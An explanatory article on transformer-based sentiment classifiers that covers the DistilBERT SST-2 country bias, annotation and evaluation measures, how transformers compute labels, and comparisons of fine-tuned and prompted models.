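# Transformer language models as sentiment classifiers: accuracy, social bias and the difficulty of auditing them

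## What sentiment classifiers do and where a wrong score matters

A sentiment classifier is a program that labels or scores a text by how positive or negative it is. Companies use them on product reviews and customer messages, and researchers use them on news and social media posts. The most accurate ones are transformers, neural networks that compute a vector (a list of numbers) for each word or word piece in a text by repeatedly mixing in information from the others. Developers first pretrain a transformer to predict words in a very large body of unlabelled text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts labelled for sentiment.

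One popular classifier, a version of the transformer DistilBERT fine-tuned on sentences from film reviews, scores a factual sentence very differently depending on the country it names. It gives "This film was filmed in France" a 0.89 probability of being positive, but only 0.08 when Afghanistan replaces France. Both figures appear in the classifier's model card (the documentation published with a model), Hugging Face's *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2* (2019). Hugging Face, which hosts and distributes machine-learning models, uploaded the classifier in December 2019. On 22 March 2022 it added a warning about the bias, along with a world map of the scores by Aurélien Géron, who wrote a machine-learning textbook. The company describes the bias as one against "underrepresented populations", which fits the map only loosely. India scores high, and Géron pointed out, in remarks that appear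 in Analytics India Magazine's *Why does DistilBERT love movies filmed in India, not Iraq?*, that Germany is one of the few Western European countries on the negative side.

Language Log's *Annals of AI bias* (2023), a post on a linguistics blog, reported in September 2023 that the model had been downloaded 3,727,871 times in the preceding month. A later, undated listing, Hugging Face's *DistilBERT release*, shows 3.38 million downloads. The numbers are high partly because Hugging Face's software uses this model by default when a programmer asks for "sentiment-analysis" without naming one, according to the course page *Behind the pipeline*. Programs also fetch model files automatically, so download counts are a poor guide to how many people rely on the scores.

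### The task and its labels

Sentiment analysis can classify a whole text, a sentence, or a particular target within it. *Beneath the Tip of the Iceberg* (Poria, Hazarika and colleagues, 2020) points out that the first two levels assume a single sentiment towards a single thing. That is often reasonable for a product review, but it fails for a sentence such as "The acting rescued a terrible script", which praises the acting and condemns the script. Target-level analysis labels each target separately. In "John dislikes the camera of iPhone 7", it would apply the negative label only to the camera.

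Target-level classification is both more useful and harder in news. A news article may name a dozen people and express no attitude towards most of them, so the neutral class dominates, as *RuSentNE-2023* (2023) notes. When an article does express an attitude, it often does so indirectly. *Towards Target-dependent Sentiment Classification in News Articles* (2021) found that journalists convey sentiment largely by describing what a person did, whereas product reviewers state it directly, for example by calling a camera awesome.

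Classifiers also differ in their labels. Some use only positive and negative, some add neutral, and others use five steps from very negative to very positive. Others return a continuous score, for instance from 0 to 1. The DistilBERT classifier has two classes and returns a probability for each, which add up to one. It gives "I hate this so much!" 0.9995 for negative and 0.0005 for positive. These numbers express the model's confidence in a label, not the strength of a feeling, although users can easily confuse the two. A positive probability of 0.08 for the Afghan film therefore means 0.92 for negative. With the usual cut-off at 0.5, the two film sentences get opposite labels.

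Nils Reimers, then a researcher at Hugging Face, objected to Géron that the fault lay mainly in this design, because a model without a neutral class has to predict some sentiment for a neutral statement. This is a reasonable objection, since neither available label is right for the film sentence. But it doesn't explain why the forced choice depends so heavily on the country, and adding a neutral class doesn't always fix the problem. *Sentiment bias towards countries*, in the documentation of the Malay-language software library Malaya, repeats the film test on a three-class transformer. The model labels the sentence neutral (0.90) with Israel but negative (0.93) with Malaysia, though this is only one sentence tested on one model.

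### The writer's feeling and the pleasantness of the topic

Calling the film scores wrong assumes a view of what a score should measure. "The war has created millions of refugees" describes something terrible but doesn't show how the writer feels. *A Practical Guide to Sentiment Annotation* (Mohammad, 2016) uses that sentence to show why people who label texts for training and testing disagree when told only to choose positive, negative or neutral. The more detailed of the paper's two proposed questionnaires has separate questions about the speaker's emotional state, the speaker's attitude towards the main target, and how most people regard that target. For "Mugabe killed millions during his rule", the answer to the first question is "unknown".

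The distinction measurably affects how people label text. In *Sentiment Analysis in the News*, Balahur, Steinberger and colleagues (2013) studied 1,592 quotations from English-language newspapers, each with a known speaker and target. In the first attempts, their annotators agreed on fewer than half. Agreement rose to 60% once the researchers told them to judge only the sentiment towards the target and ignore whether the news itself was good or bad. Further rules, including a ban on using background knowledge, raised it to 81%. The same group had noticed that automatic systems tended to confuse sentiment towards a target with good or bad news. During the 2008 financial crisis, the systems gave people in the news negative scores even when those people were trying to improve matters.

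Much of the argument about bias depends on which of these a classifier ought to report. If sentiment means the writer's feeling, the film sentence contains none, and the gap of 0.81 between France and Afghanistan is simply an error. If the score should instead reflect how pleasant the topic is, a defender of the model could reply that Afghanistan often appears in reports of war, so the low score records a real association in the language. Mohammad notes that many applications do need descriptions of bad events to be marked as negative. But a film location is not a bad event, and the DistilBERT scores are also a poor measure of popular opinion. A Language Log post makes this point with a series of sentences about food. In the comments, the linguist Mark Liberman reported a score of 0.984 negative for barbecue and 0.972 positive for "Let's go eat babies".

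### Methods before transformers

The oldest approach uses word lists, or lexicons, that give each word a fixed value. Balahur and colleagues gave positive words 1 point, strongly positive words 4, negative words -1 and strongly negative words -4, then added up the points near each mention of the target. Most of the lists they tried did worse than the 61% that a program would achieve by calling every quotation neutral. The best result, 82%, came from combining two lists and counting only words within six places of the target. The method failed on irony and on criticism without emotional vocabulary, such as a remark that a politician had been doing favours for friends. Later systems added rules for negation and for intensifying words, though no set of rules could cover every construction. The main advantage of a word list is that anyone can see which words produced a score.

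Linear models replaced the hand-made values with learned ones. The program counts how often each word occurs in a text and computes

score = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ,

where c₁ is the count of the first word in the vocabulary, w₁ is its weight, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the weights until positive texts in a labelled collection tend to score above zero and negative texts below it. Among the early examples that Poria and colleagues describe is work from 2002 that sorted reviews in this way. The counts discard word order, so "not dull, just good" and "not good, just dull" get exactly the same score. The weights remain open to inspection, however. If such a model had learned to penalise the word "Afghanistan", a reader could look up the weight and see it.

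Recurrent neural networks restored information about word order. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time, updating a running vector from its previous value and the new word. A final layer turns the last vector into a label. Because reading "not" changes the vector, the network can learn that "good" means something different after it. A related design from 2013, the recursive neural tensor network, combined words along the grammatical structure of the sentence. Its developers also created the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of film-review sentences with sentiment labels on every phrase. SST-2 is its two-class version. These networks needed a lot of labelled text. They also lost the readable list of weights, because each word's influence now depended on everything the network had read before it.

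### Accuracy and F1

Accuracy is the number of texts that a classifier labels correctly, divided by the number of texts in the test. It can mislead when one class is much larger than the rest, as in news. Take 100 sentences, of which people have judged 80 neutral, 10 negative and 10 positive. A program that answers "neutral" every time has an accuracy of 80% and is useless. Now suppose that a real classifier gives these labels:

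| People's judgement | Classifier: negative | Classifier: neutral | Classifier: positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative (10) | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Neutral (80) | 8 | 64 | 8 |
| Positive (10) | 0 | 2 | 8 |

It gets 8 + 64 + 8 = 80 sentences right, so its accuracy is also 80%. F1 separates the two programs. For a given class it combines precision, the share of the classifier's uses of that label that are correct, with recall, the share of the true members of the class that it finds:

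F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The real classifier labels 16 sentences negative and is right on 8 of them, a precision of 0.50. It finds 8 of the 10 negative sentences, a recall of 0.80. Its F1 for the negative class is 0.62. The F1 is also 0.62 for the positive class and is 0.86 for the neutral class, so the plain average over the classes, known as macro-F1, is 0.70. The program that always outputs "neutral" finds no negative or positive sentences, so by convention its F1 is zero on both classes, and its macro-F1 is 0.30.

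Neither measure is designed to detect social bias, a systematic difference in scores or errors that depends on a social group rather than the sentiment expressed. Hugging Face reports that the DistilBERT classifier is 91.3% accurate on SST-2's development set, a collection of labelled sentences held back from training, in the same document that gives the France and Afghanistan figures. A classifier can have high overall accuracy and still make large errors on country names if few of the test sentences name a country, because those errors barely change the average. Detecting them requires a test that changes only the country name in a sentence.

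### Uses of the scores and kinds of harm

*Bias Beyond English* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues, 2023) reports that sentiment systems run in many products and in hundreds of languages. Robyn Speer's tutorial *How to make a racist AI without really trying* (2017) lists social media monitoring, customer feedback and automatic stock trading as uses. It is harder to learn which model produced a particular score. Géron was sure that market analysts applied the DistilBERT classifier to financial news, and doubted that they corrected for its country bias, but he named no firm. But the labelling-software company Datasaur states in *Sentiment analysis* that its sentiment feature runs on this exact model. If customers accept the suggested labels and train new classifiers on them, the bias could spread to those classifiers. Microsoft also offers the model in its catalogue as "generally available",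 and its entry, *distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-sst-2-english*, repeats the warning about France and Afghanistan in full.

The country effect would matter directly in social science research that compares sentiment across countries. *Sentimental Content Analysis and Knowledge Extraction from News Articles* (2018) scored news about six countries sentence by sentence and ranked the countries, with Germany the most positive in politics. The study used NLTK, a general-purpose language toolkit, so the DistilBERT figures don't count against its findings. But a classifier that reacts to country names would bias any comparison of this kind. Collecting more articles would not help, because averaging reduces random errors but not systematic ones.

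Sentiment classifiers can also do harm when their scores are correct. *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2021) names the suppression of dissidents and the manipulation of voters as dangers, and a more accurate classifier would make it easier for a government to find its critics.

Researchers commonly distinguish two kinds of harm that fall unequally on social groups. Representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group as inferior or unpleasant, whether or not anyone loses something tangible. Labelling a film negative because it was shot in Afghanistan is a small example. Allocational harm occurs when a system's output leads to a group receiving less of some resource or opportunity. Suppose a platform used the classifier for content moderation and held back every post whose probability of being positive was below 0.10. The sentence about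 Afghanistan, at 0.08, would wait for a moderator, while the sentence about France would appear at once.

A lower score can benefit the group that receives it. If a customer-service department answered the most negative messages first, the same bias would move customers who mention Afghanistan up the queue, and customers who mention France would wait longer with equally serious complaints.

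## How a transformer turns a sentence into a sentiment label

The DistilBERT classifier from the film example processes every text in the same steps, and "The film was not bad" is short enough to follow through all of them. DistilBERT's design comes from BERT, a 2018 Google model. BERT is in turn based on the first transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation.

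### Tokens and embeddings

A program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 entries (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018). Common words such as "film" and "bad" have their own entries, but the program splits a rare word into several pieces. It also puts a special marker before the text and a separator after it, so the example sentence becomes seven tokens.

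A learned table stores a row of 768 numbers, called an embedding, for each token in the vocabulary. At this stage, "bad" has the same embedding in every text. The model then adds a vector for the token's position in the sequence. Without this vector, the model would ignore word order, as a word-count model does.

### Self-attention

The embedding of "bad" contains nothing about the word before it. Self-attention brings that information in. For every token, the model multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The queries of all the tokens, stacked as rows, form a matrix Q, and the keys and values form K and V in the same way. The output is

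softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V.

The product QKᵀ holds one score for every pair of tokens (the ᵀ means that K's rows and columns are swapped). Each score is a dot product, calculated by multiplying the matching entries of one token's query and another token's key and adding the results. The higher the score, the more the second token's value vector contributes to the first token's result. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would leave training with almost no signal to learn from. They therefore divided the scores by √d, where d is the length of a key. In BERT, d is 64, so the scores are divided by 8. Softmax then raises e to the power of each scaled score and divides by the total for the row, which gives positive weights that sum to one. Multiplying these weights by V gives a weighted average of the value vectors for each token.

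Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scaled scores in the row for "bad" are 2 for "not", 1 for "bad" and 0 for each of the other five tokens. Raising e to each score gives 7.39, 2.72 and five 1s, which add up to 15.11. Dividing by that total gives weights of 0.49 for "not", 0.18 for "bad" and 0.07 for each of the others, so about half of what arrives at the position of "bad" comes from "not". "The film was bad" contains no "not", so "bad" ends up with a different vector. Anyone who has the model can print these weights, though researchers dispute whether they explain a prediction.

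Each layer of BERT runs twelve of these calculations side by side, each with its own matrices. It combines the results and adds them to the token's previous vector, so the original information isn't lost. A small feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. BERT's standard version has twelve such layers and DistilBERT has six. Any two tokens connect directly within a layer, whereas in a recurrent network, information about the first word has to be preserved through every intermediate step to reach the last one. However, the number of scores grows with the square of the text's length. Seven tokens need 49 scores per calculation, and 128 tokens need 16,384.

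### Why "not bad" defeats word counts

No choice of weights lets a linear word-count model handle negation in general. For "bad" to score below zero and "not bad" above it, the weight of "not" must be positive. But for "good" to score above zero and "not good" below it, the same weight must be negative. A developer could count "not bad" as a single word, but "not a bad film" and "not at all bad" would need entries too.

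In a transformer, the effect of "not" can depend on the word it goes with. Attention combines information from the two words, and the feed-forward network can respond to the combination because it replaces negative intermediate values with zero. For example, one unit in that network could compute max(0, n + m − 1), where n is 1 if the vector carries information from "not" and m is 1 if it carries information from "bad". The unit's value is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. If "bad" contributes −2 to the final score and this unit contributes +3 when active, "not bad" scores +1. Another unit could lower the score for "not good". Real networks spread such information over many units that nobody designed, so the example proves only that a transformer can represent negation, not that a particular model gets it right.

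### From a summary vector to a probability

The last layer outputs seven vectors, but the classifier needs one label. BERT uses the final vector of the opening marker as a summary of the text. The marker has no meaning of its own, so its vector can collect information from the other tokens as it passes through the layers. Devlin and colleagues warn that this vector becomes a meaningful representation of the sentence only after fine-tuning.

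A linear layer then computes two scores from the summary vector, one for negative and one for positive, each with its own set of weights. Each score is a weighted sum, as in a word-count model, except that the inputs are 768 learned numbers instead of word counts. A final softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the scores for the example sentence were −1.0 for negative and 1.5 for positive, the probability of positive would be e^1.5 / (e^1.5 + e^−1.0), or 0.92.

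A score of 0.92 means a 92% chance that the text is positive only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 92% of the texts with this score are positive. Chatterjee and Barber (2026) point out in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* that neural networks are often poorly calibrated because of overfitting.

### Pretraining and the main model families

DistilBERT has 66 million adjustable parameters, but SST-2 has only about 67,000 labelled training examples. Pretraining gets around this shortage by using ordinary text, whose own words serve as the correct answers. BERT's developers picked 15% of the tokens at random and trained the model to predict them from the rest of the text. They replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a mask symbol. Because that symbol never appears in the texts the model handles later, they swapped another 10% for random tokens and left the last 10% unchanged.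 The training text was 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia. None of it had sentiment labels, but the task still teaches the model something about sentiment. For example, learning that complaints tend to come together helps the model fill the gap in "The food was cold and the service was ___".

The alternative is to predict each word from the words before it. For a text x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, training then maximises

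log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …,

where p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) is the probability that the model gives to the third token after seeing the first two. Masked-word training instead adds up log p(hidden token | visible text) over the hidden positions. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *XLNet*, compare the two approaches. A next-word model sees only the left-hand context, while a masked-word model uses both sides. But a masked-word model predicts each hidden token separately. If both words of "New Zealand" are hidden, its guess for one takes no account of its guess for the other.

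XLNet was designed to combine the advantages of earlier models. It keeps the words of a sentence in their places but predicts them in a random order, using only the words already revealed. Over many orders, it learns to predict each word from context on both sides, without a mask symbol. RoBERTa, from Facebook, kept BERT's architecture but changed the training. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) concluded in *RoBERTa* that BERT had been undertrained. They used 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16, chose new words to mask each time a passage came up, and dropped a task in which BERT had to judge whether one passage followed another.

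DistilBERT is a compressed BERT. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, produced it by distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the output of a larger "teacher". Ordinary masked-word training accepts one answer, the word that the writer used. The student learns from the teacher's whole list of probabilities instead. For the last word of "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful ___", BERT favours "day" and "life" but also gives some probability to "future", "story" and "world", so a single gap carries information about many words. The training loss for this part is

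−(t₁ log s₁ + t₂ log s₂ + …),

where t₁ is the teacher's probability for the first vocabulary entry and s₁ is the student's. The developers added the ordinary masked-word loss and a third term that pulls the student's internal vectors into line with the teacher's. They also started the student off with every second layer of BERT, which halved the depth and cut the parameters from 110 million to 66 million.

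Their tests show how much DistilBERT depends on its teacher, BERT. Removing the ordinary masked-word loss lowered the average benchmark score by only 0.31 points, while starting from random weights instead of BERT's layers lowered it by 3.69. DistilBERT could also have inherited any associations that BERT had formed with country names.

### Fine-tuning with labelled sentences

To make a sentiment classifier, a developer removes the part of the network that predicts words and attaches a new two-label layer with random weights. Training on labelled sentences then adjusts all the parameters, including the embeddings and the attention matrices. The quantity to reduce is the cross-entropy loss, which for one sentence is

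loss = −log p(correct label).

If a sentence is positive and the model gives that label a probability of 0.92, the loss is 0.08. If the probability is 0.08, the loss is 2.53, so a confident mistake produces a much larger loss than a confident correct answer. After each batch of sentences, the training program calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the loss.

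Hugging Face reports that it trained its DistilBERT classifier for three epochs, or passes through the data, with a batch size of 32. With 67,000 examples, that comes to about 6,300 updates. The learning rate, which scales the size of each update, was 0.00001 (1e-5) after a warm-up of 600, which presumably means that the rate rose gradually over the first 600 updates. This is half the lowest rate that Devlin and colleagues tried when they fine-tuned BERT. Small updates help the model keep what it learned about language in pretraining, but they may also leave unwanted associations in place. The maximum length was 128 tokens, which is ample for a sentence from a film review but not for a news article.

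Fine-tuning takes little computation. Devlin and colleagues reported that each of their results could be reproduced from their pretrained BERT in at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors. This is a large part of why so many classifiers are built from the same few pretrained models.

### Prompted models

Generative models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, are transformers pretrained to predict the next word. They can classify a text without fine-tuning, which means their parameters don't change. The user writes an instruction and adds the text, and the model continues with a word such as "positive". *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, distinguishes zero-shot use, where the prompt contains only an instruction, from few-shot use, where it also contains solved examples, typically 10 to 100. A zero-shot user needs labelled data only to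 check how accurate the answers are.

With prompting, the result depends on how the user words the request. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, tested this on SST-2 and six other datasets, using fairly small models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. Ten of their prompts for SST-2 stated the task and the permitted labels. Another ten followed the review with an unfinished sentence such as "All in all, the film was". After these vague prompts, one model gave the words "positive" and "negative" probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³¹, so the label depended on comparing two words the model was very unlikely to write. Clear instructions often raised accuracy and reduced the variation between prompts, although two of the models did worse with them on SST-2. Adding two solved examples per label helped most consistently.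 Much of the reported sensitivity to wording therefore comes from poor prompts, which a careful user can avoid.

Stronger models also seem to give steadier results when the prompt changes. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) asked models to label social media posts as joy, sadness, anger or fear, using four versions of the question with the options in different orders. The standard deviation of F1 across the versions was 1.3 points on a scale of 100 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and 7.3 for Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model. The task was emotion classification, which is close enough to sentiment classification for the contrast to be informative.

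The same prompt can also produce different answers. A generative model computes a probability for every possible next token and usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities by dividing the scores by a number T before the softmax. With the earlier scores of −1.0 for "negative" and 1.5 for "positive", and no other options, the model would write "negative" in about 8 runs out of 100 at T = 1 and in fewer than 1 out of 100 at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, it would always choose the more likely word. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that in practice even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical output, because of how graphics processors handle calculations in parallel, and that GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature. A fine-tuned classifier involves no random draw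 and outputs the 0.92 probability directly.

Random sampling can affect comparisons between countries. If a prompted model labels the French film positive and the Afghan one negative, the difference might come from sampling, and only repeated runs can show whether it does. A stable overall score doesn't rule this out, because two runs can make the same number of errors on different texts.

Several companies now offer what Piccolo and colleagues call decision models, which sit between the two approaches. These models take a question with a fixed list of options and return a probability for each option, with no training by the user. Their output therefore looks like a fine-tuned classifier's, but the mechanism is undocumented for the two commercial systems in the study, so a user can't tell where the probabilities come from.

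### The size of the country effect

The difference between 0.89 for France and 0.08 for Afghanistan is easier to interpret in log-odds, the scale the model uses just before its last step. The odds of a label are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. With two labels, softmax makes the log-odds of positive equal to the positive score minus the negative score.

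| Country in the sentence | Probability of positive | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.89 | 0.89 / 0.11 = 8.09 | +2.09 |
| Afghanistan | 0.08 | 0.08 / 0.92 = 0.087 | −2.44 |

Changing the country moves the score by 2.09 + 2.44 = 4.53 and the odds by a factor of about 93. Because the published probabilities are rounded, the true factor could be between about 83 and 105.

A shift of this size wouldn't change the label of every sentence. The classifier gives "I hate this so much!" log-odds of −7.60, and adding 4.53 would raise its probability of being positive only from 0.0005 to 0.04. In a linear word-count model, replacing "Afghanistan" with "France" would always change the score by the same amount, the difference between their two weights. In a transformer, a word's effect depends on the words around it, so there is no reason to expect the same replacement to change another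 sentence's score by exactly 4.53.

Tracing the shift backwards through the network is possible but not very informative. The two inputs differ in a single embedding. The first attention layer lets that difference spread to the other tokens, and by the last layer it can affect every number in the summary vector. If each word is one token, the six layers together output about 37,000 numbers for this sentence, and a programmer can print them all for both countries and subtract. But none of these numbers is labelled "country", "war" or "quality of the film". Fine-tuning supplied correct answers only for whole sentences, not for the steps in between, so training never required the model to record why "Afghanistan" should lower the score.

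## How much accuracy transformers gained, and where the gain stops

Most accuracy figures for English sentiment classifiers come from two collections of film reviews. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank has 11,855 sentences. Three crowd workers rated each sentence, and each phrase within it, on a slider from very negative to very positive, and the developers averaged the ratings. SST-5 sorts the averages into five classes, while SST-2 drops the neutral sentences and merges the rest into two. The other collection, IMDb, has 50,000 full-length reviews, half of them for training. Its labels come from the reviewers' own star ratings. A review counts as positive if it gave the film at least 7 stars out of 10 and negative if it gave 4 or fewer, and the collection leaves out reviews with ratings in between.

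### Scores before and after pretraining

In 2013, the treebank's developers reported that their recursive network was 85.4% accurate on two classes and 45.7% on five. Five years later, Devlin and colleagues reported 94.9% on SST-2 for the larger version of BERT. RoBERTa and XLNet then reached 96.4% and 97.0% on the development set. On IMDb, accuracy rose from 88.9% in 2011, when the collection appeared, to 96.8% with XLNet. The error rate fell by about two-thirds on SST-2 with BERT, and by slightly more on IMDb.

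Pretraining had already produced most of the improvement in accuracy before BERT, so the transformer design accounts for only part of it. The best earlier SST-2 score that Devlin and colleagues listed was 93.2%, from a recurrent network pretrained on product reviews. BERT removed about a quarter of that network's remaining errors.

Classifying sentiment into five classes remains much harder. A BERT classifier from 2019 labelled about 55% of the SST-5 sentences correctly. *The Association of Transformer-based Sentiment Analysis with Symptom Distress and Deterioration* (2026), a study that applied this classifier to psychotherapy sessions, describes that score as the best known at the time and later gains as very moderate.

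### Why pretraining helps

A word-count model learns weights only for words in its labelled examples, so if "lacklustre" never appears there, it has no effect on the score. A pretrained model has processed "lacklustre" in many contexts and gives it a vector similar to the one for "dull", so labelled examples containing "dull" also affect how the model scores "lacklustre". Pretraining also teaches the model how words modify one another. Fine-tuning then only has to connect what the model has learned to the labels, which should take fewer examples.

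A recent experiment on Nepali suggests that a pretrained model can classify sentiment well with few labelled examples. In *NEPSEE*, Baral, Nepal and Basnet (2026) labelled sentences from politicians' and journalists' tweets as positive, neutral or negative. NepBERTa, a BERT model pretrained on Nepali news, reached a macro-F1 of 0.833 after fine-tuning on only 224 of these sentences. The best model based on counts of words and letter sequences scored 0.766 with all 2,235 training sentences. NepBERTa reached 0.877 with the full set, so ten times as many labels added only 0.044. But pretraining doesn't guarantee good results from so few examples. IndicBERTv2, another pretrained model, scored only 0.481 with 224 sentences and needed a quarter of the data to reach 0.838.

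The same researchers found that NepBERTa's default software settings deleted about 45% of the vowel signs and similar marks in the Nepali text. Restoring them raised its macro-F1 from 0.793 to 0.877, with the same network and labels, but lowered the score of a different Nepali BERT from 0.817 to 0.721. A test that used no sentiment labels, in which the models guessed hidden tokens, explains the difference. NepBERTa guessed 52% correctly with the marks and 21% without them, while the other model guessed 7% with them and 65% without. The other model's pretraining text had evidently lacked the marks. Each model classified sentiment best when the spelling matched its pretraining text, which is good evidence that the accuracy depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

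### Fine-tuned and prompted models

In *Sentiment Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2023) compared prompted models with smaller specialised ones on 26 datasets. The prompted models did well on simple positive-or-negative tasks but fell behind on those that needed finer or more structured labels. Piccolo and colleagues report that in a 2024 comparison by Bucher and Martini, small fine-tuned models beat GPT-4 and Claude on every task when the larger models were given no solved examples.

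Newer models give different results. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, tested both approaches on the two film-review collections. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?*, tested them on reviews from Turkish online shops, and Baral and colleagues tested them on their Nepali sentences. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) adds results for a language with little labelled text. The table shows the best score out of 100 for each approach, measured as accuracy for the Turkish reviews and macro-F1 for the rest.

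| Texts | Classes | Best fine-tuned model | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb reviews | 2 | RoBERTa, 94.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 96.5 |
| SST-2 | 2 | BERT, 94.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 94.4 |
| Turkish shop reviews | 3 | BERTurk, 83.7 | Qwen3 32B, 77.3 |
| Nepali tweets | 3 | NepBERTa, 87.7 | Claude Opus 5.5, 89.6 |
| Nepali tweets | 5 | IndicBERTv2, 73.4 | Claude Opus 5.5, 83.8 |
| Low-resource language | 3 | AfroXLMR, 53.6 | GPT-5, 62.2 |

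The tie on SST-2 probably overstates BERT's accuracy relative to Claude's. The study's training, validation and test sets add up to 67,349 items, the size of SST-2's standard training file, which contains phrases as well as whole sentences. If the test items came from that file, a sentence could be in the training set while a piece of it was in the test set. This overlap would help BERT, which was fine-tuned, but would do almost nothing for Claude, which was prompted. Claude also needed solved examples to match BERT, and scored 91.8 without them.

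On the Turkish reviews, BERTurk, a BERT model pretrained on Turkish, beat Qwen3 32B only because it classified neutral reviews better. BERTurk made 208 errors in 1,274 reviews, and Qwen made 289. BERTurk correctly identified 61% of the neutral reviews and Qwen 31%, a difference of about 85 reviews. When Karakaş and Şimşek left the neutral reviews out, Qwen scored 90.8% and BERTurk 90.4%. One review labelled neutral says roughly "buy a size larger than your own, it's tight, medium quality", which another annotator could reasonably have called negative. Through fine-tuning, BERTurk could learn where these annotators drew the line, whereas the prompted models had no examples to learn from. Even logistic regression on word counts, trained on the same labels, beat Qwen with 79.6% accuracy.

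The Turkish study may understate what prompting can do. The researchers deleted common function words from the reviews, possibly including words like "but" that signal a mixed opinion, and they tested no model with more than 32 billion parameters.

Baral and colleagues used larger models and gave them the human annotators' instructions, including the rule to judge the writer's sentiment rather than the event. With three classes, Claude's lead over NepBERTa was within the margin of error. With five classes, Claude was clearly ahead of both leading fine-tuned models. Those models had little chance to learn the extremes, since the two annotators agreed on a strongly negative label for only 14 training sentences. But the test avoided most of the difficulty in the Turkish data, because it included only sentences whose three-class label both annotators agreed on. Size still mattered, as Qwen3.5-9B,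 a small open model, scored 79.0 on three classes, well below NepBERTa.

Generative models can be fine-tuned too. Paredes Amorin, Python and Weisser (2025), in *Fine-tuning of lightweight large language models for sentiment classification*, trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on financial news and tweets. Llama 3 8B did best, with an average accuracy of 0.90 on four English datasets. It still reached 0.87 with a tenth of the training data. When it was only prompted, without examples, it averaged 0.55 across those four datasets and a Chinese one.

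All three beat FinBERT, an older BERT model for financial text, but that comparison is less convincing. FinBERT's scores fell by as much as 30% as the researchers gave it more labelled examples, which would normally raise them. The researchers suspect overfitting, or that new training erased what the model had learned before. They also used the same training settings for every model apart from batch size, and these may not have suited FinBERT.

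The evidence is conflicting on whether large language models label emotions, such as joy and disgust, better than BERT-style models. In *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.2 clearly outperformed every fine-tuned BERT-style model. In *Semantically Enriching Investor Micro-blogs for Opinion-Aware Emotion Analysis* (2026), RoBERTa had a macro-F1 of 48.1 on investors' posts, compared with 30.1 for GPT-5.

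The best prompted models now match or beat fine-tuned ones when the instructions make the meaning of the labels clear. Fine-tuned models still do better when the labels follow a local convention and there are enough examples to learn it from. They are also far cheaper to run. Valdes Gonzalez estimated that, at January 2026 prices, classifying a million IMDb reviews would cost about $33 with RoBERTa and $1,175 with Claude.

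### Small differences and disputed labels

Scores on the two-class tests are now so high that the remaining differences mean little. SST-2's development set has 872 sentences, so RoBERTa's 96.4% and XLNet's 97.0% differ by five sentences. For a classifier that is 95% accurate, sampling error alone is about 1.4 percentage points either way.

Wrong labels also limit the score. If a two-class model has a true accuracy of a, a share e of the test labels is wrong, and the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, then

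measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

The second term covers cases where the model and the label are both wrong. If 3% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model would score 97%, a model with a true accuracy of 98% would score 95.1%, and one with 96% would score 93.2%. A score above 97% would be a bad sign, since the model would have to reproduce some of the labelling mistakes to reach it.

People often disagree about a sentence's sentiment, which leaves no agreed label to score a model against. Baral and colleagues had two people label every sentence independently. Where both gave a sentiment label, they chose the same one of five labels for 49.5% of sentences and the same one of three for 65.5%, so one annotator would have scored 65.5% on the three-class test if the other's labels had been the answer key. They chose opposite sentiments for only 2.4% of sentences. Most disagreements were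 about whether a sentence was neutral, a label that one annotator used for 45% of the sentences and the other for 29.5%. The researchers removed 1,704 sentences because of such disagreements, so the published scores of nearly 90 apply to an easier set of texts.

### Test data seen in training

A model can also score well because its training data included the test. IMDb's reviews and their star ratings have been on the web for years, so a model pretrained on web text may have trained on both. This could explain Claude's lead over RoBERTa on IMDb, but so could the length of the reviews, since a long review gives a capable model more evidence than a short phrase. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, acknowledge that they can't tell whether the models they tested had trained on the public datasets they used, because the developers haven't documented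 the training data.

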